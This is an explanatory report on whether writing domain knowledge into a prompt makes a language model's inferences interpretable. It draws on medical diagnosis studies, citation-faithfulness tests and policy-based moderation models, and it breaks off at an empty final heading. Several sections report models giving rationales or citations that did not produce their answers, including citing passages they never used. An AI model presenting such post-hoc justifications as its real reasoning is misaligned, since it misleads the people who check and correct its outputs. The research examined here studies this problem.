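# Does Putting Domain Knowledge in a Prompt Make a Language Model's Inferences More Interpretable?

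## What domain knowledge in a prompt is, and what "interpretable" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and a prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. A prompt usually contains a question, along with any instructions, documents and data the user thinks the answer will need. Specialists often add knowledge from their own field, such as a pharmacist's dosing limits or an engineer's procedure for tracing a fault. Explicit domain knowledge means the facts, rules or methods of a field that someone has put into the prompt. People who do this in medicine, science and engineering often report that the model's inferences become more interpretable, because the answer now comes with a rule that a reader recognises.

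Whether they are right depends on what "interpretable" means. The word covers several properties, and an inference can have some without the others. The main risk is that the answer repeats the knowledge in the prompt but was not produced by it.

### How a prompt affects an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The computation depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so two users with different questions run the same parameters on different text.

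*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula *y = M([p, x]; θ)* for a prompt with added guidance. Here *x* is the question, *p* the added text, *θ* the parameters and *y* the output of the model *M*. The output depends on both *p* and *θ*, and nothing in *y* shows which part came from *p* and which from *θ*.

Most current models use the Transformer design. Its central step is attention, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes as a weighted sum. For each position in the text, the model computes a score against the other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. This is how a "30" near the top of a prompt can affect a verdict forty lines later, though it may not, because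 the weights also depend on the model's parameters. When researchers write that a model conditions on its prompt, they mean only that the probabilities depend on the text, which does not imply that the model follows it.

### Stored knowledge and supplied knowledge

Stored knowledge is what a model learned in training and can use even when the prompt doesn't include it. Many papers call it parametric knowledge, after the parameters that hold it. The usual test is to ask for a fact without supplying any outside material; the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fill-in-the-blank questions of this kind. A model that completes "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" has stored the fact.

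That example comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which also tests what happens when the two sources conflict. Its prompts make a false statement, for instance that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. An answer of "Warsaw" comes from storage and an answer of "London" from the prompt. Both kinds of answer were common across the 31 models tested. Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often, but rewording the question could shift the balance by tens of percentage points within a single model. In one model of 2.8 billion parameters, inserting unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that matched the statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered that share. Plant cells have no bearing on capitals, so a change in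 the answer after a change in the prompt does not by itself show that the model has used the prompt as a person would use a fact.

Fouilhé and colleagues also checked what each model could recall without a false statement in the prompt. Some small models that had seemed to follow the prompt on questions about who wrote a book turned out to have no stored answer. Agreement with the prompt is more informative when the model has a stored answer that the prompt contradicts.

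These conflicts are artificial. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports that such conflicts are rare in documents retrieved for real fact-checking, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject the information they are given. In everyday professional use, the prompt and the model's stored knowledge mostly agree, which is good for accuracy but makes the two sources much harder to tell apart.

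Song and colleagues go further, holding that prompting mainly activates knowledge the model already has. They distinguish it from retrieval, where a search system fetches passages from an outside collection and adds them to the input. This distinction seems too sharp here. A rule reaches the model as text whether a pharmacist types it or a search system fetches it, and if the rule is one hospital's private protocol, the model cannot have learned it in training. Their description fits better when the added text is an instruction such as "answer as a pharmacist", which contains no facts about pharmacy.

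### What people put in

Facts and rules are the simplest kind of domain knowledge to add to a prompt. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four models to review 100 invented patients with kidney disease and find protective drugs missing from their treatment. The prompt gave numerical thresholds for two drug classes, such as a blood potassium of at most 4.8 for finerenone, a drug that protects the kidneys. The models found 97% to 100% of the omissions in both classes. For a third class, inhibitors of the renin–angiotensin system, the prompt gave only a general indication, but the scoring used a rule the models were not given for patients with very poor kidney function. In those patients, agreement with the rule ranged from 85% for one model to 10% for two others.

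Yeh and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect scores mainly reflect "prompt adherence rather than independent clinical reasoning". The contrast is suggestive, but it doesn't cleanly test whether the knowledge came from the prompt or from training. International guidelines also make no recommendation on starting the third class in those patients, so the models had little settled guidance from either source. For the first two classes, the models could have scored much the same by recalling published guidance as by using the thresholds in the prompt.

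A second kind of addition is a method of reasoning, such as working out kidney function first, checking each drug against it, and then looking for interactions. A method need not contain any facts about drugs. It shapes the written reasoning (the steps a model writes before or with its answer), but the content of those steps still has to come from the rest of the prompt or from what the model learned in training.

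The third kind is case evidence, the particulars of the patient, sample or machine in question. One prompt in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* describes an elderly patient with a kidney filtration rate of 62 and lists five drugs with their doses. It asks whether any dose should change and requests sources. It includes no dosing rule, so any limit in the answer must come from outside the prompt.

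Giving a model case evidence does not guarantee that the model will use it either. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in which a change to the patient, such as a different age, decides whether a safety rule applies. Across 28 models, mean accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary fixed cases and 45.1% on these questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions of a case right less than half the time. Models often mentioned the changed detail in their rationale but still gave the familiar warning as their answer. Hou and colleagues point out that a right answer on a fixed case may reflect only a remembered association between a drug and a risk.

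### The metformin example

In an invented example, a doctor asks a language model whether to prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug. The prompt includes the rule "do not give metformin when eGFR is below 30" and the patient's eGFR, which is 25. eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower values mean worse function. The model answers no and explains that 25 is below the limit of 30 in the rule provided.

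A model trained on public text had probably learned the rule long before the doctor typed it. In April 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) ordered manufacturers to put the same limit on the label of every medicine containing metformin, a drug that about 14.4 million Americans had received from outpatient pharmacies in 2014. The limit has since had a decade to spread to leaflets and textbooks.

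So the model could reach the same output by at least two routes. It could take the 30 from the prompt, compare it with 25 and answer no. Or the word "metformin" next to a poor kidney value could be enough to trigger a learned refusal, and the model could cite the doctor's rule because it is in the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) uses the name "Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis" for the general idea that models recall a memorised response and skip the intermediate steps. The model could also combine the two routes. The citation and the correct verdict would be the same in every case, so neither shows which source the model used. Separating the routes requires a case in which they lead to different answers, such as one with an altered rule.

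The difference doesn't affect this patient, but it matters to a hospital that sees the citation, concludes that the model applies whatever rules it receives, and then adds a rule of its own that differs from the public one.

### Three things that can be transparent

The doctor's prompt is useful in that anyone can read the instructions. A colleague might notice that the rule omits part of the FDA label, which also advises against starting metformin when eGFR is between 30 and 45. But this transparency is a property of the prompt, which a person wrote, and the instructions would be just as readable if the model ignored them.

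The output text can be transparent too. A reader can go from the rule to the patient's value to the verdict and see that each step follows.

The process is transparent only if a reader knows what actually produced the answer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, similarly describes transparency as some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. In its strictest form, a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Adding a sentence to the prompt brings nobody closer to doing that for a model with billions of parameters. Lipton also denies that rules are transparent merely because they are rules, since a list can be too long for a reader to understand. The same must be true of a prompt that contains several hundred rules.

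Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, which offers useful information about an output without revealing how the model works. On one sceptical reading, a rule the model cites is only a post-hoc explanation. Lipton advises that any claim of interpretability should specify a definition. A report that a prompt "made the model interpretable" is incomplete unless it specifies whether that means the instructions, the text or the process.

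### Plausibility, faithfulness and grounding

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on earlier, looser usage to define two standards for judging an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. To illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and wrongly believes it gives the model's actual reasons.

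Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by asking experts whether an explanation looks right or helps them decide. They imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each answer, but instead highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so cannot match it exactly. An explanation might be faithful enough to rely on for one task or range of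 inputs, but not for another.

Grounding is agreement between the output and the material in the prompt. Some researchers also call this faithfulness; Augenstein, for example, writes that models are "less faithful to long contexts". This report keeps the two terms separate because a reader can check grounding using only the prompt and the output. In a sample answer from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical question-answering system, the statement that metformin commonly causes diarrhoea has a label pointing to a retrieved guideline. Anyone with the guideline can check whether it supports the statement, but this doesn't show whether the model needed the guideline.

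Grounding can also fail where the reader can see it. A worked case in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) lists metformin as contraindicated for a patient with an eGFR of 38. The guidance it cites doesn't support this, since it recommends caution below 45 and stopping the drug below 30. The database entry quoted next does support it, with a contraindication threshold of 45. A quick reader would miss the conflict with the first source and see only a confident verdict with references.

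The invented metformin answer does better than that. It is plausible and it is grounded. Its faithfulness is unknown.

### The model and the world

These are all explanations of a model's output, but scientists often want a model to give them an account of the process in the world that produced their data. This account is an inferred mechanism, such as a formula, a causal link, or a diagnosis with its cause. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, define a mechanism as a pair *(V, f)*, where *V* is a set of entities with their properties and *f* is the activity through which they change. They complain that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and that doing the first does not reliably achieve the second. In one experiment they cite, models trained on planetary orbits predicted the paths accurately, but probes of their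 internal workings did not find Newton's mechanics.

Suppose the model in the metformin example adds that the patient's nausea comes from lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which metformin has caused because the kidneys are failing. Blood tests can help check this claim about the patient's body, but they can't show whether the claim played any part in the model's verdict. The model could give the right diagnosis but a false account of how it got there, or it could accurately describe a bad inference.

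Lipton recounts a real case of the second sort. Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Someone who read the model correctly, but concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk, would have given asthmatic patients lower priority for treatment.

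## The case that stated knowledge lets a reader check the inference

Doctors often judge a colleague's diagnosis without knowing what the colleague was thinking. They check whether it follows from the findings and the rule that connects them to it. People who write domain knowledge into prompts hope to judge a language model's conclusions in much the same way. A doctor can follow an argument about eGFR, a measure of kidney function, even though nobody can trace the model's calculation through billions of parameters.

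Stating the knowledge in the prompt gives the model terms that the reader also knows, so it explains the metformin answer with a kidney value and a limit. The reader can also check each step against the stated rule. If the model had written that 25 is above the limit of 30, a doctor would notice immediately. If the rule itself is at fault, as with the missing caution for values between 30 and 45, the doctor can fix it by rewriting a line of the prompt, whereas a fault in the model's parameters would need retraining.

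This argument can hold even if the written steps didn't cause the answer. Faulty reasoning is still a useful warning as long as it tends to accompany wrong answers, and researchers can measure whether it does.

Many people who claim that stating knowledge in a prompt lets a reader check the inference have not tested it. HevaDx, a system for diagnosing and treating malformed blood vessels, gives a language model the diagnosis, the patient's history and the relevant clinical guidelines. According to *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, clinicians can then "verify exactly how" the model arrived at a treatment. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* describes a prompt containing rules drawn from physicians' flowcharts, and calls this "interpretable prompt-based supervision". The same prompt tells the model, in capital letters, not to use the guideline unless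 it is unsure of its answer, so some recommendations may not depend on the guideline. Both papers' claims describe a design rather than a measured result. In chemistry, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* that prompts rich in domain knowledge partly make up for the models' lack of explicit physical constraints, but they warn that interpretability "does not automatically imply physically correct mechanistic reasoning".

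### Diagnostic reasoning prompts

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) made an early case for the claim, and tried to measure part of it, in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They define interpretability as what lets a person explore qualitative relationships between inputs and outputs. A post-hoc explanation could meet that definition.

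The researchers wrote four prompts, each modelled on a way that doctors reach a diagnosis. The differential-diagnosis prompt asked the model to list possible conditions and then narrow them down. The intuitive prompt asked it to work from known associations between diseases and their symptoms, signs and laboratory results. The analytic prompt asked for the underlying physiology or biochemistry. The Bayesian prompt asked for a starting probability and an update after each finding. For comparison, an ordinary prompt asked only for a step-by-step deduction.

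All five prompts included the same two example cases, each solved in that prompt's style of reasoning. In one case, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless after hip surgery and has petechiae, tiny spots of bleeding under the skin. The analytic solution explains how fat from the bone marrow can block small vessels in the lungs and brain. The ordinary solution mentions the surgery, the spots and the need for oxygen, and concludes that she has a fat embolism. The ordinary prompt therefore contained medical knowledge too, so the experiment compared styles of reasoning more than prompts with and without domain knowledge.

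The test used 518 diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam, without the multiple-choice options. Two blinded physicians graded each answer. GPT-4's results exclude 20 of the questions because of technical errors.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
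| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-4's scores with the diagnostic prompts did not differ significantly from its score with the ordinary prompt. Savage and colleagues also tried about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where GPT-4 scored 38% with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential-diagnosis prompt, also not a significant difference. They had expected the diagnostic prompts to do better. Their explanations include that GPT-4 had already got all it could from the case descriptions, and that it reached its answer first and then wrote a rationale in the requested style. Since accuracy gives no reason to prefer the diagnostic prompts, Savage and colleagues' argument for using them rests on what a doctor can do with the rationale.

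Sample outputs in an earlier version of the paper, a 2023 preprint by Savage, Nayak and colleagues with the same title, show how a reader might find an error. The patient is a woman with a cough and fever who recently went hiking in Mississippi, and the correct answer is histoplasmosis, a fungal lung infection common in that region. With the differential-diagnosis prompt, GPT-3.5 listed five candidates, none of them histoplasmosis, and chose coccidioidomycosis, a different fungal infection. A doctor reading this output can see where it went wrong, which the diagnosis alone would not have shown.

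GPT-4 got the diagnosis right with all five prompts, but its Bayesian rationale contains an invented fact. It raises the probability of histoplasmosis from about 25% to 30% because the patient's inhaler has not helped, but the case description says only that she uses one for asthma. The Bayesian prompt's second solved case gives three successive probabilities for Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart, and then mistakenly gives the final one for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. A careful reader can find and correct this mistake, though nobody has shown that it affected the results.

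### What a visible error tells a reader

The preprint did not establish whether the rationales were logical and accurate, and left that to future work. The published paper added a first audit. Two of the physician authors read 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis rationales without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade, and marked any false logic or inaccuracy. They found such errors in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

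A doctor using the system needs these figures the other way round, as the chance that an answer is wrong given that its rationale contains an error. At 78% accuracy, 100 answers would include 22 wrong ones and 78 right ones. About 14 of the wrong answers would come with a visible error (65% of 22), and so would about 14 of the right ones (18% of 78). In symbols:

*P(wrong | error) = (0.22 × 0.65) / (0.22 × 0.65 + 0.78 × 0.18) ≈ 0.50*

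So an error in the rationale raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 22% to about 50%, and a rationale with no visible errors lowers it to about 11%. This helps in deciding which answers need a second look, but it is a poor basis for rejecting them. A doctor who rejected every answer with a faulty rationale would lose about as many right answers as wrong ones, and would still accept about a third of the wrong answers because their rationales had no visible errors.

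The calculation assumes that the audited rationales are typical of the whole test, but Savage and colleagues audited the first 100 rather than a random sample. If GPT-4's accuracy on those was also 78%, the figure of 65% comes from only about 14 faulty rationales. The results for right answers are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per rationale, but if 18% of the rationales had at least one, the average must be at least 0.18. If the average is correct, no more than 11% of right answers had a faulty rationale, and an answer with a visible error in its rationale would have at least a 62% chance of being wrong.

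Savage and colleagues withheld the question from the reviewers to imitate a physician who assesses the model's account of a case without examining the patient. Such a reader can't spot an invented fact like the failed inhaler, so a doctor with the patient's notes might find more errors than the audit did. On the other hand, each rationale included the model's diagnosis. A reviewer who could tell from the listed findings that the diagnosis was wrong might have looked harder for a fault, or counted the diagnosis itself as one. Either would make the audit look more informative than it is.

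### Whether the diagnostic prompts deserve the credit

Savage and colleagues didn't audit any rationales from the ordinary prompt. Their results suggest that errors in a differential-diagnosis rationale carry some information, but can't show that the diagnostic prompt is the reason. GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step answers might have been just as easy to check.

An audit of an older model suggests that faulty reasoning can point to wrong answers even without a worked example of a diagnostic method in the prompt. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) used one-line cues with no solved cases. One cue was "Let's think step by step", and the other four added a short medical phrase such as "like a medical expert". A medical expert annotated 50 of the rationales that InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, produced for licensing-exam questions.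 The expert found incorrect reasoning steps in 86% of the rationales for wrong answers and 12% of those for right ones. That gap is wider than the one Savage and colleagues found, although there were only 16 right answers, the questions were multiple-choice, and the two audits used different criteria for an error. The medical cues also did not significantly improve accuracy over the generic one.

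Newer models write out long chains of reasoning without being shown how. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 100 licensing-exam questions with a short instruction to consider medical knowledge, guidelines and logic. The instruction supplied none of these, and the model got 93 right. One of the questions it got wrong was about a patient with porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that makes skin blister in sunlight. The model rejected the usual first treatment, removing blood, because the patient's iron stores were normal. Moëll and colleagues point out that the treatment can work even then. An expert who reads the model's reasoning can therefore identify the mistaken rule, and could put the correct one in the next prompt.

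They also found that answers with longer reasoning were more often wrong, while those with less than about 5,000 characters of reasoning were usually right. A reader could use that signal without knowing any medicine. But the finding is tentative because it rests on only seven errors. They also closely analyzed only the wrong answers, so their analysis doesn't show how often right answers contain similar mistakes.

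To credit the diagnostic prompts, someone would have to show the same blinded reviewers both kinds of rationale for the same questions and compare how well the errors they found in each kind separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Experts' reasoning in plain language

Doctors have names for their methods of diagnosis. In other fields the knowledge is harder to state, and FLAME is an attempt to capture it. Li, Shi and Ward (2026) present the system in *Enhancing Predictive Model Learning via Domain-Knowledge Augmented Latent Feature Mining*. They designed it to infer unrecorded facts about a person, such as the kind of support that person needs, and to use them in predictions. Chicago Booth Review's *Can a Machine-Learning Model Reason Like an Expert?* (2025) describes one application, an Illinois programme that offers people convicted of minor offences rehabilitation in the community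 instead of jail.

Experts first wrote 40 rationales in ordinary language, showing how to identify a client's main problems, rank them, and match them with services. In an example of this reasoning, a client has unstable work and left school before the tenth grade, which suggests low socio-economic status. He is also single, uses drugs and lives in a high-crime area, which suggests a lack of social support. He therefore probably needs education, treatment for drug use and community service.

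A case manager might object that a single man can have a close family, and the chain shows exactly where that objection applies. A column of numbers from a statistical method would not show where to object.

In FLAME, though, Li and colleagues also had a language model generate 3,000 more rationales, using the experts' as examples, and then trained GPT-3.5 on the result. Much of the experts' reasoning therefore ends up in the model's parameters. A case manager can't change the assumption about single people just by deleting a sentence from the prompt, because the training examples contain it too.

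Adding the inferred needs to the recorded data raised the best conventional model's score for predicting how clients would leave the programme from 84% to 92% on ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model separates different outcomes. Li and colleagues could not check those inferences directly because the programme's records don't include the clients' needs. In a separate test, they hid a recorded feature, the client's assessed risk level, and had FLAME infer it. FLAME was right 77% of the time, against 58% for the best traditional method. They also found that removing public socio-economic data about clients' neighbourhoods made the model much worse at extracting useful features, so the supplied knowledge helped.

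Li and colleagues tested interpretability by having six criminal justice experts and two students rate 50 rationales from 1 to 5, and the average for "interpretability" was 4.36. Raters were asked how clear and understandable the reasoning was, so the score measures plausibility. In a further test, raters took 60% of FLAME's rationales for human writing and 75% of the human ones for FLAME's. This result, which Li and colleagues regard as a sign of quality, shows that the rationales resemble an expert's, but a wrong inference could come with an equally convincing rationale. The hidden risk levels would suit an audit like that of Savage and colleagues, because the correct levels are known.

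### Written policies in content moderation

Companies already use stated rules on a large scale to decide which posts, images and messages to block. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples but never receives the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models with downloadable parameters. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, and produces a verdict and its reasoning. According to OpenAI, developers can review the reasoning to see how the model reaches its decisions, and can revise the policy without retraining.

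OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes a sample spam policy with numbered rules. SP2.a covers unsolicited promotion, while SP0.d permits a single promotional message in context, such as a welcome guide for a new subscriber. A developer can require the model to return the numbers of the rules it applied. If the model labelled a welcome guide SP2.a, a moderator could see that the exception in SP0.d had failed and reword it. The guide recommends having the model decide first "then justify briefly", so the justification follows the verdict, although the model also produces longer reasoning beforehand in a separate channel.

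OpenAI uses an internal version, called Safety Reasoner, to screen output from its image generator and its video generator, Sora 2. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. Outside experts have helped write rules for the public models. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces policies written as prompts, with advice from child-safety organisations, on six subjects including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. Mistral now has a similar model, Shieldstral, which *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses as a baseline. The Iris classifier itself uses the older approach, in which the model receives no policy when it runs.

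OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measures accuracy but does not test whether people who read the model's reasoning can tell good decisions from bad ones. In one test, the prompt contained several policies at once, and an answer counted only if it was correct under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model that OpenAI specially trained to create it. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A developer who edits the policy in response to such a passage could be correcting a rule that had nothing to do with the error.

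### Tracing a decision to a rule and editing it

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on tracing in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, in versions ranging from brief definitions of each label to all 177 rules, and asked them to quote the passages that supported each decision. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cited much the same rules when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) and less similar rules when they disagreed (0.58). The differences made sense, since on posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen considered safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. A policy writer could take that as a sign that the definition and the exceptions need a clearer boundary.

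Detailed rules also improved the decisions. They roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1, a score that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, by up to 25%. The F1 gain was measured on a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which human reviewers judged only 27 unsafe. Yet 95% to 96% of each model's decisions stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received, and Gemma never cited about half of the rules. Most posts may be easy cases, or the standards the models learned in training may be close to Bluesky's.

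Changing what a policy permits is a harder test than adding detail to it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested systems that screen images under changing policies, where one set of rules may allow an image that another forbids. Existing models often detected risky content but did not reliably follow the changed policy. Someone who tries to correct such a model by editing its rules therefore cannot rely on the edit to change its decisions.

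Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, accept that changing a sentence in a prompt is an appealing substitute for retraining. They object that a moderator's rules are only one set of instructions among several, and that those of the company that built the model take priority. A rule that looks firm may therefore conflict with other instructions, and the person who wrote it can learn its effect only by testing it.

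Practitioners seem to share the doubt. In a small study for *AutoSpec* (2026), ten people with experience of machine-learning systems reviewed decisions to block or allow an AI agent's actions. They proposed exact edits when the decisions came from formal rules, but when the decisions came from a language model, they doubted that a few changes to the prompt would fix one mistake without letting through actions that the system had correctly blocked.

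## The case that it only informs an explanation given after the fact

Sceptics argue that the model reaches its answer by other means and uses the knowledge in the prompt only to explain that answer afterwards. If so, a doctor who traces a verdict to the limit of 30 in the prompt would be wrong to assume that the limit helped to produce it. The cited rule would be a post-hoc explanation, much like those that researchers produce for models that give no reasons.

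### How a post-hoc explanation works

The standard example is SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP takes a prediction that a model has already made and divides it among the features, which are the separate pieces of input, such as a person's age or income. The result is a sum:

*f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M*

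Here *f(x)* is the prediction, *φ₀* is the average prediction when none of the *M* features is known, and each other *φ* is the amount credited to one feature. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the expected prediction when it is revealed.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small model that illustrates both the arithmetic and how it can be misread. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. The average output over the four possible inputs is 0.75.

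Suppose both features are 1, so the output is 1. Revealing the first feature first moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing the second then adds nothing. In the other order, the second feature moves it from 0.75 to 1.25, and the first brings it back down to 1. The first feature's movements are +0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero. The second's are 0 and +0.5, which average to 0.25. These scores correctly add up to the total change of 0.25, but the second feature gets all of it, even though the first alone fixes the output and the second then makes no difference. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading. The scores do measure average movements, but many readers will think they measure something else.

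In practice the software also has to estimate the averages by filling in the hidden features with values from a sample of other cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different sample can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

Still, SHAP derives its scores from the model's own calculations, whereas a language model's sentence about a rule has no comparable link to the calculation behind its answer.

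### Knowledge that arrives before the answer

People who put domain knowledge into prompts can fairly point out that a rule in a prompt is there before the model writes anything, whereas SHAP explains a prediction that has already been made and so cannot change it. In the diagnostic prompts that Savage and colleagues wrote, even the solved examples put the reasoning before the diagnosis.

The sceptic accepts that the rule comes before the answer but denies that this settles whether the rule affected it. A rule placed early in the prompt can affect the answer, but the model can also use it to justify an answer it would have produced anyway. If the doctor deleted the metformin rule, the model would probably still advise against the drug and might cite the FDA label instead. In that case, the rule would have changed only the explanation. A rationale written before the answer can still be "after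 the fact", because the phrase refers to what determined the answer.

Savage and colleagues offer three explanations for why the diagnostic prompts didn't change GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 may have settled on its answer first and written the rationale afterwards, the case descriptions may have allowed no higher score, or GPT-4's way of reasoning may be so unlike a doctor's that doctors' strategies don't help it.

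The accuracy figures don't favour the sceptic's explanation over the other two. They don't even show that the diagnoses stayed the same, since a model can get the same score with two prompts by answering different questions correctly. GPT-3.5 also did significantly worse with two of the diagnostic prompts, so the requested style must have changed some of its answers.

In *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*, Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) describe prompts as a way to encode domain knowledge and improve answers, but warn that fluent step-by-step explanations are "often post-hoc rationalizations". A prompt can improve what a model writes without making its explanation a record of how it reached the answer. Their proposed workflow leaves interpretation and final conclusions to human experts.

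### Citing a passage the model did not use

Research on citations gives the sceptic firmer support. Many systems give a model passages and ask it to mark which one each statement came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also helped to cause it. A model that has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany could answer from memory, then find a passage that agrees and cite it, which they call post-rationalization. To a reader, this citation would look the same as one to a passage the model had used to produce its answer.

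To test for this, Wallat and colleagues copied a few words from a model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked the question again. When the passage was on a relevant subject and the model repeated its statement, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and a stricter way of counting, and found rates of 9% to 15% on questions based on Wikipedia. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon. This shows that a few matching words can change which source a model cites, but the answer may still have come from the Ledger article.

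Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers came from the passages or from the model's memory. They replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. An answer that still gave the original fact must have come from memory. Depending on the model, this was true of 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. Four of the six models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as for claims that followed the passages. So the sceptic is right about a minority of these answers, and the presence of a citation doesn't help a reader identify them.

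The usual automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to how the check works, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That explains ordinary use well, but it fits their experiment less well because the altered passages no longer contained the date in the answer. A competent checker should have detected this, so the failure seems partly due to the checkers.

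### Rudin's alternative

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when a decision seriously affects someone's life, people should use a model they can follow directly instead of explaining one they can't. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If the explanation is right in nine cases out of ten, the reader can't tell whether it is right in the current case.

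An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model that used race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so the simpler model could reproduce the scores using a feature that COMPAS may not use. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

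Rudin proposes an alternative in which domain knowledge limits the form of the model itself. For instance, a designer could require that a predicted risk never fall as kidney function worsens. That constraint would hold for every patient, whereas a language model's output can violate the same rule stated in its prompt. Rudin also reports that three short rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

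Rudin's claim that simple models usually lose little accuracy applies mainly to tables of meaningful features, such as ages and test results, so it is less relevant to a hospital that wants a system to read free-text notes. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also doesn't transfer directly to a language model's rationale for a single answer, which might happen to be accurate. The COMPAS example does transfer, because a rationale that cites the metformin rule fits the verdict perfectly even though the rule may not have influenced it.

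### E-MDD, step by step

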